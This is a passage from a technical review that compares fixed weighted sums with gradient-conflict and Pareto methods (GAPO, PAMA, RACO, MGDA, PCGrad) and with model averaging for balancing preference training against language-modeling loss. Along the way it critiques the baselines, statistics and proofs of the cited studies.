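Hu and colleagues worked out when weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off in a network with two linear layers, one shared by all k tasks and one specific to each. All tasks use the same inputs and squared error. The result depends on q, the width of the shared layer.

If q is at least k, the network can reach the lowest error on every task at once, so the front is a single point, which any positive weights reach. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for capacity, and the theorem covers the two extremes, q = 1 and q = k − 1. Each task's best linear predictions form a vector. For q = 1, weighted sums cover the whole front if flipping the signs of some of these vectors can make every dot product between them nonnegative. Flipping signs is harmless because each task's own layer can reverse the sign of its output. For q = k − 1, the same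 condition applies to the inverse of the matrix of dot products.

The condition is always sufficient. To prove that it is also necessary, Hu and colleagues assume that the front is connected and rule out some degenerate cases, though they need neither assumption for three tasks. If the prediction vectors are random and symmetric around zero, the probability of meeting the condition for q = 1 falls as 2^(−O(k²)), so with many tasks weighted sums will nearly always miss part of the front.

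With two tasks, however, the condition always holds. If the vectors have a negative dot product, flipping one makes it positive, and the same works for the inverse matrix. With three tasks, flipping one vector changes the sign of two dot products, so if all three are negative, at least one stays negative whichever vectors are flipped. This theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a weighted sum of one preference loss and one pretraining loss to miss part of the front.

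Their experiment used three tasks that fail the condition, each predicting the torque of one robot arm joint. They trained 100,000 linear models with random task weights and q = 1. The results clustered where one or two tasks did well and left much of the middle of the front empty, while MGDA reached a balanced point there. So a weighted sum can miss useful trade-offs even after a thorough search, at least in a model this narrow.

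Large language models do not fit these assumptions well. They are nonlinear, their training examples differ between objectives, and preference optimization and language modeling share one next-token distribution instead of using separate output layers. Hu and colleagues note that the front also shrinks to a point in sufficiently wide nonlinear networks. Chat prompts and web pages usually differ enough for a language model to distinguish them, so a sufficiently large model might do almost perfectly on both objectives. In that case, the alignment tax would mostly reflect training that stops short of the front. When both objectives apply to the same context, as in the three-token example, a real trade-off remains at any model size.

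Even that trade-off need not produce a bulge. The language modeling loss and the KL penalty are convex functions of the model's probabilities, and expected reward is linear in them. A model that could set its probabilities freely in every context would therefore have a convex front, and sweeping γ would cover it. Any bulge for this pair of objectives would have to come from sharing parameters across contexts. Nobody appears to have measured whether that happens with pretraining loss.

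### GAPO on helpfulness and harmlessness

Researchers have tested Pareto methods on language models mainly on trade-offs between preferences. Li, Zhang and colleagues developed Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), which divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p and then applies MGDA. They trained Mistral-7B with PPO on two rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and scored the results with the same reward models. Each cell in the table gives the helpfulness score, then the harmlessness score.

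| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts | HH-RLHF test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2.33 / 1.78 | 5.75 / 5.25 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 / −11.77 | 9.44 / −5.02 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 / 13.05 | −2.53 / 13.07 |
| MGDA | 7.34 / 5.94 | 10.90 / 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 / 7.92 | 12.56 / 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 / 6.81 | 12.87 / 9.58 |

GAPO beat MGDA on both rewards, but with two objectives it reduces to simpler rules. For p = 1, the rescaled gradients have equal length, so their shortest weighted average always gives each a weight of one half, which is the equal-length rule. For p = 2, GAPO's update points in the same direction as PCGrad's whenever the gradients conflict.

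It is also unclear which rule the experiment used. The main text applies the weights to the rescaled gradients, while the implementation notes apply them to the original losses. With p = 1, the version in the notes would be an equally weighted sum. In either case, the researchers computed the weights from only the last layer's gradients to save memory.

This comparison does not include a fixed weighted sum. Li and colleagues compared one only with P-GAPO, a variant that scales both gradients to length 1 and adds them with user-chosen weights. They ran both methods with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO mostly did better at 0.4 and 0.6, while the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. They plotted these results without giving numbers. Four weights are enough to sketch a trade-off curve, but Li and colleagues report no further tuning of the weighted sum, and the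 mixed results do not show that P-GAPO is better across the Pareto front.

### PAMA's closed form

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, argue that methods such as MGDA and CAGrad require too much computation for large models. They estimate 10¹² operations per update for ten objectives and ten billion parameters. A backward pass through a model of that size uses about as many operations on 25 tokens, so the operation count is not prohibitive. Storing a separate gradient for each objective is a more serious problem, though it is manageable with two objectives.

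Their method, PAMA, avoids separate gradients by working with the advantages of each action (a choice of token). It first sets negative advantages to zero, then replaces MGDA's problem with an upper bound and minimizes (Σ cᵢAᵢ)², where Aᵢ is the action's advantage for objective i and the weights cᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. If all the advantages are positive, the solution puts all the weight on the smallest. If any advantage is zero, the minimum is zero.

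An action with advantages of 0.5 for harmlessness and 2 for length would therefore be reinforced with a strength of 0.5, while one with advantages of −1 and 2 would not be reinforced. Applied this way, PAMA reinforces only actions that did better than expected on every objective.

He and Maghsudi prove convergence to a Pareto stationary point, but their proof treats the policy's output as a single number. This simplification removes the conflict the method is supposed to resolve, because both objectives' gradients for a single action are multiples of the same vector and can't point in opposite directions once negative advantages are removed. The difficulty arises when different objectives favor different answers, which compete for the same parameters.

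They compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum of the rewards and with a method they call MGDA-UB. The results below are average test rewards.

| Model and reward | MGDA-UB | Fixed weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2, length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

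PAMA scored higher than the weighted sum on both rewards with GPT-2, which has 125 million parameters, across eight random seeds. With LLaMA-2, it scored 0.57 higher on harmlessness but produced much shorter answers, about 440 characters compared with 750. He and Maghsudi present this as success on both objectives, but the model may only have reached a different trade-off between them. They used one seed for the larger models and report neither the baseline's weights nor any search over them.

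The MGDA-UB baseline in the PAMA paper uses the same bound as PAMA but keeps negative advantages. The difference in their results may therefore come mostly from dropping negative advantages, which a developer could also do with a weighted sum. The paper does not compare PAMA with a weighted sum that drops them.

### RACO and clipped CAGrad

RACO, introduced in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), applies CAGrad to several DPO losses, one for each objective. It starts from the user's weighted sum of the gradients. CAGrad then computes weights for a correction to that sum, and RACO caps each of these weights at the one the user gave that objective. The researchers found that without the cap, the correction often favored the objective that mattered less to the user.

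They prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step size, RACO can settle only at stationary points of the same weighted loss that ordinary training minimizes. A toy example in their appendix shows what this means. Two objectives with weights of 0.05 and 0.95 disagree about every answer, and each method takes 100 steps:

| Method | Loss with weight 0.05 | Loss with weight 0.95 | Weighted loss |
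|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| CAGrad with the cap | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Training on the plain weighted sum ends with the lowest weighted loss. The theorem that clipping speeds up training compares CAGrad with and without clipping, not CAGrad with ordinary gradient descent.

The larger experiments favor RACO. One used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with one DPO loss for quality and one for brevity. The better summary was the longer one in 60% of the pairs, and on those pairs the two losses had exactly opposite gradients. Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B at five quality weights from 0.2 to 0.8, and RACO's trade-off curve lay outside the weighted sum's for both models. With a quality weight of 0.8, all methods improved Llama's quality score, but only RACO also improved brevity.

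Each score measures how strongly the model favors the summary that one objective prefers. On a pair where the objectives disagree, the two scores add up to 1, so the model can't raise both. RACO's joint gains must therefore come from the other 40% of pairs, where the objectives agree. The gains are real, but they don't show that RACO found a compromise on the pairs where the objectives disagree.

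They also used RACO to train four Qwen and Gemma models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-5.1 compared the models' answers with those from the weighted sum and from AMoPO, another multi-preference method. RACO's win rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5% with a helpfulness weight of 0.8, and from 47.0% to 71.1% with equal weights. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts with ties counted as half, which would give each a standard error of about 5 points, so several of the smaller leads could be due to chance.

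The RACO study has the most useful weighted-sum baseline of the three because it covers five weights in each experiment. But Chen, Li and colleagues tuned RACO's correction radius c for each group of models, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8, and otherwise used default DPO settings. They report no matching search over the baseline's learning rate or β. RACO's advantage was largest at unequal weights, where P-GAPO had none, so the results conflict on where a Pareto method should help.

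### Replacing one preference with pretraining loss

These experiments measured trade-offs between rewards or between DPO losses, but none measured a trade-off against pretraining loss. The results would transfer to pretraining loss only if a method also worked when the model starts near the optimum of one objective and when the two losses are computed on different texts.

PAMA does not meet the second requirement as it stands, because it needs every objective to score the same sampled answer. The model did not generate the pretraining text, and that text has no advantage values. The shortcut in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* finds MGDA's weights with one backward pass, but it relies on a shared representation of the input, so it does not apply directly either.

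RACO can start preference training from a pretrained model because its update stays close to a weighted sum, but it could greatly amplify noise. In the earlier example, the perpendicular gradients have lengths 1 and 0.02. With equal weights and c = 0.4, the language modeling loss would improve least, so CAGrad directs its whole correction along that loss's short gradient and multiplies the gradient's effective weight by about 21. The cap changes nothing here, because the correction contains only one gradient and RACO rescales it to a fixed length after capping. If 99% of the short gradient's squared length is noise, most of the correction is noise too.

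RACO's benefit may also not carry over to other kinds of conflict. Its summarization data contained many exactly opposed pairs, whereas most published gradient cosines for language models are near zero. When two gradients are perpendicular, a small gradient descent step on any positively weighted sum of the two losses lowers both, so a conflict correction has little to fix.

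## Multi-task learning tests against a tuned fixed weight

Few of the language model studies so far tried more than five fixed weights. Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, have trained hundreds of models for a single comparison. PCGrad, GradNorm, CAGrad and Nash-MTL all come from this field. In 2022, two groups reported that optimizers of this kind did not reliably beat a plain weighted sum. Later studies found problems where the optimizers clearly beat equal weights, but few where they clearly beat well-chosen weights.

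### Translating into two languages

The experiment closest to language modeling is about translation. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained one network to translate from English into two languages. Each task's loss is the language modeling loss on the translation, given the English sentence, so the experiment pairs two language modeling losses and doesn't include a preference objective.

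They began with French (40.9 million sentence pairs) and Chinese (26.0 million), expecting languages this different to interfere with each other. They kept the network small, at 120 million parameters, so that the languages would compete for capacity. Sampling set the fixed weights, so if 30% of the training examples were French, the French loss had a weight of 0.3. For one trade-off curve, they trained 54 models, using six learning rates for each of nine French shares from 10% to 90%.

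They compared this curve with the results of MGDA, PCGrad, GradNorm, random weights and IMTL, which chooses an update at the same angle to every task's gradient. With two tasks, IMTL's update has the same direction as the equal-length rule's. They used the same batch size, number of steps and range of learning rates for all the optimizers as for the fixed weights, and also tried six values of α for GradNorm.

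Every optimizer's results fell on the curve traced by the fixed weights, so none improved on them. In most runs the optimizers' weights barely changed during training, so they were effectively fixed too. Replacing Chinese with German (4.5 million pairs) gave the same result.

For Romanian, which had only 610,000 pairs, the training losses still formed a trade-off curve, but on held-out text one mixture, about 30% Romanian and 70% French, was best for both languages. The optimizers gave the two languages nearly equal weights and did clearly worse, because the network overfitted the Romanian examples. With equal sampling, a full run would go through the Romanian data about 330 times, compared with 200 times at a share of 30%. An optimizer that uses only training gradients and losses can't detect this overfitting, which a developer can find by sweeping the weights and checking held-out text.

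Xin and colleagues also measured how much an incomplete search can distort a comparison between methods. They simulated searches over three learning rates, each ten times the last, and shifted the starting value. The best result varied 6 to 7 times as much between these searches as between random seeds. A new method's gain can therefore be statistically significant across several seeds and still be due to a poorly tuned baseline. Many of the language model comparisons, including RACO's, may have this problem.

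The optimizers' ranking also depended on each language's weight in the final score. MGDA scored higher than PCGrad and GradNorm when French made up 90% of the score, but lower than both when the languages were weighted equally. Optimizers that reach different points on the same curve will change rank in this way whenever the scoring changes.

### Images and robot control

The same group trained 1,960 models to label each pixel and estimate depth in CityScapes, a set of street photographs. The labeling loss is about ten times as large as the depth loss, and most of the best models were trained with a labeling weight below 0.2. The optimizers fell well short of the fixed-weight curve.

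On CelebA, where a network predicts 40 attributes of a face, the choice of optimizer mattered less than the learning rate and the amount of regularization. Published error rates ranged from 8.71% to 9.99% for weighted sums and from 8.69% to 10.01% for PCGrad. In their own tests, Xin and colleagues got 9.23% for weighted sums and 9.35% for PCGrad. Their error rates were lower on the validation data they used to choose the models, at 8.73% and 8.89%, and they suspect that some earlier papers reported validation results.

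Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*) gave every task a weight of 1, without tuning, and added standard protections against overfitting: early stopping, a penalty on large parameters, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They compared the resulting sum of task losses with five optimizers on overlapping handwritten digits (ten runs per method), CelebA (three runs), CityScapes and simulated robot control. No optimizer consistently beat it. Overlapping confidence intervals from three runs rule out a large advantage, but a small one is still possible.

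Their explanation is that the optimizers themselves protect against overfitting. When they removed dropout and the parameter penalty on CelebA, training on the plain sum overfitted early, while the optimizers delayed overfitting about as well as a parameter penalty did. MGDA and IMTL also ended with a larger summed gradient than the plain sum, so they had stopped further from the minimum of the summed loss. A developer can get a similar effect with less computation by stopping training early.

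The two groups disagree about whether equal weights are good enough on CityScapes. One reason may be that Kurin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint separately for each metric. The scores for different tasks can then come from different checkpoints, which can hide a trade-off that a single model would have.

Only the robot experiments here use reinforcement learning. Each task has its own reward, so each pair of objectives consists of two rewards. Earlier papers had reported that PCGrad beat the plain sum. Kurin and colleagues stored more past experience, penalized large parameters and changed how they normalized rewards. With these changes, the sum did about as well as the multi-task optimizers on ten tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher than the sum's, but not significantly. All of IMTL's runs crashed.

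### Random weights as a control

*Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting* (2021) proposes drawing task weights at random at every step as a simple control for any method that changes weights during training. If a method can't beat random weights, the comparison gives no evidence that its rule for choosing weights matters. The random draws average out over many steps, so if each task has the same average weight, the control is close to equal weighting with added noise.

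These comparisons usually score a method by the average percentage by which the shared network does worse than separate networks trained on one task each, so a negative score means that sharing helped. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for many methods. On CelebA it was 1.46% for random weights, 4.15% for equal weights and 3.17% for PCGrad, and random weights beat 7 of the 11 designed baseline methods. On QM9, where a network predicts 11 properties of molecules, random weights came last at 203.8%, compared with 177.6% for equal weights and 57.9% for FairGrad, which treats each update as a fair division of progress among tasks. CelebA is evidently a poor test of a weighting rule's quality compared with QM9.

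### Problems where equal weights fail

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, looked for harder problems on which the optimizers might justify their overhead. They used a three-task version of CityScapes with 19 kinds of object, QM9, and a problem in which a network had to classify one of two overlapping digits and redraw the other. The two digit tasks have gradients of very different lengths. They searched over learning rates for every method, then ran each method's best setting ten times on the digits and at least three times on the other problems.

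They then trained a new network with the weights fixed at the values an optimizer had reached by the end of training. The table gives the average shortfall in percent.

| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights copied from an optimizer | Best optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: classify and redraw | 8.95 | 3.25 | 2.14 |
| CityScapes, three tasks | 5.31 | −0.15 | −0.57 |
| QM9 | 135.7 | 53.66 | 53.62 |

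The optimizers beat equal weights on all three problems, so the conclusion of Kurin and colleagues does not hold for every problem. But the copied weights recovered 84%, 93% and nearly 100% of the improvement, without a search for better weights nearby. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues had found a similar result when they froze GradNorm's average weights. The copied weights were less stable on QM9. Weights taken from the optimizer's best run gave shortfalls ranging from about 50% to 95%, and the figure in the table comes from a run with a lower learning rate.

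On the digits, part of CAGrad's gain came from trading some classification performance for better redrawing. Compared with equal weights, it cut the shortfall in redrawing from 16.9% to 2.6% but raised the shortfall in classification from 1.0% to 1.7%.

Gama and Grassi object that the translation experiment paired tasks that were too alike. When two tasks have the same kind of loss and learn at the same speed, most optimizers settle on nearly equal weights and have nothing to correct. The objection is fair for French and Chinese, but it does not explain the Romanian result, where the optimizers settled on equal weights even though those weights were wrong.

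### Whether conflict predicts the outcome

If gradient conflict caused poor results, the amount of conflict should predict which models do badly. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* reports that models with frequent conflict early in training usually performed poorly, but that among models with less conflict, the amount was unrelated to performance. On CelebA, conflicts became more common towards the end of training while the loss kept falling, as expected of a model approaching the Pareto front. The learning rate and batch size affected the number of conflicts much more than model size did, although model size clearly affected how much the tasks harmed each other.

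Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, varied how much gradient conflict a task faced. They divided the CIFAR-100 images into 20 small classification tasks, picked three as targets, and trained each target alongside different sets of the others, with three seeds. Lower similarity between the target's gradient and the combined gradient went with sharper minima and noisier gradients, both of which researchers associate with worse performance on new data. Yet similarity had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For recognizing fish, the set of companion tasks with the lowest gradient similarity gave the best accuracy.

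This similarity measure is flawed because the combined gradient includes the target task's own gradient. If K task gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between any one of them and their sum is 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. A low value may therefore mean only that there were many tasks.

The flaw matters more for Gama and Grassi, who use a similar measure to explain when optimizers help. They report average cosines of about 0.7 for the two-task problems on which equal weights did well, 0.45 for three-task CityScapes and 0.3 for QM9. Perpendicular gradients of equal length would give 0.71, 0.58 and 0.30, and unequal lengths would lower these values. The reported cosines are therefore consistent with tasks that do not conflict but differ in number and gradient length. Well-chosen fixed weights can correct for the differences in length.

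Evidence from fixed weights supports the same conclusion. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CityScapes with 19 sets of weights. The better sets made the tasks' gradients more equal in length, but the angle between the gradients did not distinguish good sets from bad ones.

### Momentum

A possible defense of the optimizers is that standard training software undoes their changes to the gradients. With Adam's usual setting, each update direction before rescaling is 90% a running average of past gradients and 10% the current gradient. Suppose a projection method makes the current preference direction perpendicular to d_LM, but the running average has a dot product of −1 with d_LM. The blended direction then has a dot product of −0.9 with d_LM, so 90% of the conflict remains.

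Zhou and colleagues tested whether reducing momentum, the weight on past gradients, helps on two-task CityScapes. The table shows average shortfalls over three seeds, first with default momentum and then with none.

| Method | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 7.3 → 3.5 | 3.4 → 33.4 |
| CAGrad | 12.4 → 9.1 | −2.4 → 120.8 |
| Nash-MTL | 24.9 → 20.7 | −4.2 → 92.9 |
| FairGrad | 4.2 → 2.4 | 6.0 → 55.9 |

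Removing momentum slightly improved all four methods with Adam but severely harmed all four with Muon. The paper describes the benefit of lower momentum as consistent, but intermediate settings helped in some cases and hurt in others, and removing momentum made MGDA worse with AdamW, a close variant of Adam. The paper does not include the same test on a weighted sum, so the gains with Adam may be unrelated to gradient conflict.

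Their remedy lowers momentum whenever successive gradients point in different directions. Combined with FairGrad, it reduced the shortfall on CityScapes from 5.2% to 2.2% but raised it on QM9 from 57.9% to 64.9%. A version with Muon and a simple reweighting of the tasks had the best result on CityScapes, −3.1%. These comparisons include only one weighted sum, which uses equal weights and no Muon, so it is unclear how much the reweighting added.

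The baseline results also warrant caution. The same paper reports a shortfall for Nash-MTL with Adam on CityScapes of 24.9% in one table and 6.8% in another. For MGDA, the two figures are 7.3% and 44.1%. These differences are larger than any gain from the new method on that dataset.

### What it costs to find a weight

The best practical argument for adaptive weights is that they need one training run, while a sweep needs many. Only the ratios between weights matter, so with ten values for each weight, three tasks require 100 combinations and eleven tasks require ten billion. Xin and colleagues call their own grid search computationally prohibitive.

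*Population-based training* reduces the computation needed to tune the loss weights. The Qualcomm researchers trained 12 networks in parallel on DomainNet, which has six styles of image, such as photographs and sketches. Every five epochs, they replaced the worst quarter with copies of the best and slightly changed the copies' loss weights. They then trained a new network with the loss weights they found. For a small network, average accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 46.8% for equal weights, 45.1% for uncertainty weighting and 42.8% for PCGrad. On CelebA, all the methods were within about 0.1 points of each other.

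On DomainNet, accuracy rose by 4.8 points on photographs but fell by 1.6 points on sketches. The comparison with PCGrad is also weaker evidence than it seems, because PCGrad was not designed for a single task with several kinds of input.

AutoScale searches for weights within a single run. During the first fifth of training, it uses the gradients from each window of 50 steps to choose the weights for the next window. It then averages the last ten sets of weights and keeps the result fixed for the rest of training. The version that did best on two of three datasets minimizes the *condition number* of the weighted gradients, which is lowest when they are perpendicular and equal in length.

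| Method | NuScenes | CityScapes | NYUv2 | Cost on CityScapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14 | 10.62 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Best of 20 sets of fixed weights | −0.44 | −1.42 | −6.73 | 20 |
| AutoScale, condition number | −0.37 | −0.03 | −5.67 | 1.25 |
| FAMO | 2.87 | −0.92 | −1.73 | 1.02 |
| FairGrad | 0.67 | 0.65 | −6.35 | 3.3 |
| PCGrad | 4.41 | 10.07 | −1.04 | 2.1 |

The first three columns give the average shortfall on driving scenes (NuScenes and CityScapes) and indoor scenes (NYUv2), and the last gives training time relative to one run with equal weights. FAMO is a low-compute approximation of MGDA that uses only the losses. The searched weights had the lowest average shortfall on all three datasets, although picking the best of 20 results slightly overstates their performance. AutoScale came close in about a sixteenth of the training time. On NuScenes, where one run took 156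 hours, 20 runs would take more than 3,000.

The objection that tuning a fixed weight takes too much compute is much weaker for preference optimization and language modeling, because there is only one ratio to choose. The best ratio may also carry over from small models to large ones. On DomainNet and Taskonomy, a set of indoor scenes, the ranking of fixed weights changed little with model size, and OpenAI used the same γ for models from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. If training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, 54 runs on the smallest of these models take about 40% as much compute as a single run on the largest.

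An adaptive method that has its own settings, such as GradNorm's α or CAGrad's c, saves less tuning than it seems to. If a developer dislikes the trade-off it produces, running the same method again will not change that trade-off.

Computing a separate gradient for each task also takes time. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on CelebA's 40 tasks, but only 30% longer on two-task CityScapes. In the translation experiment, MGDA cut training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A network four times as deep ran at 5.5 steps per second with a plain weighted sum and improved the whole trade-off curve. The extra time matters less in preference training, because PPO-ptx already computes its two gradients separately.

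### How preference training differs

The gradients of preference optimization and language modeling differ greatly in length, which makes this pair more like the digit problem than French and Chinese. The difference is a reason not to use equal weights, and it makes an optimizer look good compared with an untuned γ. It doesn't give the optimizer an advantage over a tuned γ, because copied fixed weights recovered most or all of the gain where gradient lengths also differed greatly.

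Noisy gradients favor the fixed weight, because a constant γ does not depend on any measured gradient, whereas PCGrad, MGDA and IMTL compute their weights from gradient lengths and angles that noise distorts. The robot experiments give this some support, since reinforcement learning gradients are noisy and no optimizer had a significant advantage. Lowering momentum to preserve a projection would make the noise worse, because Adam's usual running average has only about a nineteenth of the variance of a single gradient if the noise is independent from step to step. Gradient noise matters more for PPO, which samples its responses, than for DPO.

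In the translation and image experiments, the optimizers' weights stayed almost constant or settled down, which is why fixed weights could imitate them. In preference training, which starts from a pretrained model, the true language modeling gradient starts near zero and grows, so adaptive weights would probably keep changing, and one value of γ could not reproduce the run. Adaptive weights are therefore more likely to produce different results from a fixed weight, but probably worse ones. A rule that equalizes gradient lengths gives language modeling its highest weight at the start, when it least needs protecting. With two gradients, minimizing the condition number at a given step amounts to making them equally long, so AutoScale would have the same problem. The problem would also last longer, because AutoScale would freeze a weight that it had measured while the language modeling gradient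 was short and mostly noise.

The order of training can matter too. In *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) first trained on languages with plenty of data, then on a mixture that included the scarce ones. In translation and multilingual language modeling, this consistently gave better trade-offs than constant weights. Preference training already follows a similar order, so both fixed and adaptive weights can benefit from it. Still, the result shows that a planned change of weights can outperform constant weights without measuring any conflict.

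The last difference is that developers care about abilities on unseen tasks. This favors the sweep in one respect, because a sweep can select γ on benchmark scores, as OpenAI did, while an optimizer that uses only training losses can miss the damage, as happened with Romanian. But conflict may matter more in preference training than Mueller and colleagues found on CIFAR-100. Their tasks had about 2,500 images each, which a network can memorize, so fitting the training data better did not mean doing better on new images. Pretraining text is so plentiful that preference training rarely has to repeat a passage. The model's loss on training text therefore stays close to its loss on new text, and anything that slows progress on the first also slows progress on the second.

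## Model averaging, on-policy data and replay as rival remedies

Projection, adaptive weights and Pareto methods all change how two gradients combine. Developers can also reduce the alignment tax by averaging the trained model with its starting point, by training on answers the model has just written, or by replaying better-chosen text at a fixed weight. If these remedies remove much of the tax, a method that responds to gradient conflict has less left to remove.

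### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

Let θ₀ be the parameters before RLHF and θ the parameters after it. Model averaging uses the parameters (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, with α between 0 and 1, and needs no further training. Lin and colleagues tested it on OpenLLaMA-3B. In each round of rejection sampling, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. The researchers collected the highest-scoring answers over a whole run, then retrained the starting model on them with each rival remedy added. The preference objective in their main comparison is therefore a supervised loss on high-reward answers.

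The researchers compared model averaging with early stopping, penalties on the change in weights, LoRA, distillation from the starting model, and a moving average of the weights. On plots of reward against benchmark scores, model averaging gave a better curve than nearly all of them. It was also easier to tune in this comparison, because testing another value of α requires only an evaluation, whereas testing another penalty strength requires a training run. The researchers tried three to five strengths for each penalty.

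Curvature partly explains why model averaging works. If the language modeling loss rises with the square of the distance from the original model, moving halfway back to that model leaves a quarter of the increase. If the reward follows a similar curve that peaks at the trained model, the halfway point keeps three quarters of the gain.

By the same reasoning, averaging has no advantage over fully training on a weighted sum of the losses. When both losses are convex, the minimum of L_pref + γL_LM lies on the Pareto front for any positive γ, so an averaged model can match it but not beat it on both losses. Training on the weighted sum can also do better than averaging, because it moves the model less in directions where the language modeling loss curves sharply.

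To test replay, Lin and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the supervised training, using between a quarter and four times the 400 million tokens in the preference data. Surprisingly, averaging beat replay on two of the three groups of benchmarks, common-sense questions and translation, while replay did better on reading comprehension.

They suggest that the replayed text covered too little of the pretraining corpus. They put its share at about 0.03% in one place and 0.01% in another, but their token counts imply 0.13% for the largest setting. The number of relevant passages matters more than this share, because a random sample of a given size estimates the average gradient about equally well for any very large corpus. Passages useful for translation may have been rare.

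They measured the tax against the instruction-tuned model θ₀, which may also have favored averaging, because averaging moves the weights straight back towards θ₀. Pretraining text trains the model to predict web pages and books, which need not preserve what instruction tuning added.

They also ran PPO with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting, but averaging gave a better trade-off.

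When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores rose above those of the fully trained model. The fully trained model was therefore not on the Pareto front, and some of the change in its early layers had helped neither objective, which gradient conflict does not explain well. They argue that early layers hold features useful for both kinds of task, and that averaging combines a more varied set of them. Their proof covers a simplified classifier with one layer of features.

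Their own method, Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA), gives the early, middle and late layers different values of α while holding the mean fixed. It chooses the three values by maximizing the likelihood of high-reward answers from the RLHF model. On two chat models that other developers had already trained on preferences, it improved every score slightly:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
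|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 → 9.32 | 37.47 → 38.93 | 66.34 → 66.55 | 36.55 → 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 → 11.5 | 41.15 → 42.45 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.09 → 38.71 |

Lin and colleagues recommend a mean α of 0.2. By their formula, that keeps only a fifth of the change from preference training, and it would be surprising if such a small change raised the win rate. Developers should check which model the 0.2 applies to before using it.

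### Later tests of merging

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, found averaging less effective and moved the merging into training. Let τ be the total change in weights that supervised fine-tuning made to the pretrained model, and Δ the optimizer's proposed update. Their OnDARE optimizer changes the weights at each step by

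(1 − α)F(Δ) + αF(τ)

where F sets a random selection of entries to zero. The best α in their search was about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The added term always points the way supervised fine-tuning went, whatever the model has forgotten so far, so it involves no gradient of a language modeling loss.

Three models were trained with DPO on about 61,000 comparisons. Each cell below gives two changes from ordinary DPO, both in points. The first is the change in the average over seven benchmark categories, and the second is the change in the AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

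| Method | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | +0.4 / +0.02 | +0.1 / +0.08 | +1.0 / −1.02 |
| LoRA | −0.1 / −0.23 | +0.2 / −0.33 | +0.6 / −0.16 |
| Averaging after training | +0.2 / −0.96 | −0.2 / −1.65 | −1.2 / +0.02 |
| OnDARE | +0.5 / +0.05 | +1.1 / +0.28 | +1.3 / +1.57 |

OnDARE has the best benchmark average for all three models, but ordinary DPO caused little alignment tax to remove. It left the average unchanged for the smallest model and raised it by 1.1 and 0.3 points for the others. Much of OnDARE's gain on the two larger models comes from one category, which tests whether a model switches languages unexpectedly. Without that category, OnDARE's advantage over ordinary DPO is about half a point for each model.

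For both Qwen models, averaging after training gave a lower win rate than the model had before DPO. Lu and colleagues report only one averaged model in each case, so another value of α might have done better.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting by counting the questions a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it, then subtracting the number expected from guessing. Average accuracy can hide such losses, because it does not change if a model forgets 10% of the answers and learns another 10%.

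One study averaged three 7-billion-parameter models with their starting checkpoints. Mixing in even a small share of the starting model reduced Qwen2.5-Coder's performance and severely damaged OpenThinker3's. OpenThinker, an earlier reasoning model, improved slightly overall but showed moderate forgetting. These models came from continued pretraining on code and from training on reasoning traces, not from preference optimization.

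Harmon and colleagues suspect that their checkpoints were further apart than those in most merging research, which would reconcile their result with the one on OpenLLaMA-3B. The estimate that half the distance leaves a quarter of the damage holds only where the loss is approximately quadratic, and two distant models may have a region of high loss between them.

### Training on the model's own answers

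Preference methods also differ in where their training answers come from. Data is *on-policy* when the current model generated it, as in PPO and GRPO but not in standard DPO or ordinary SFT.

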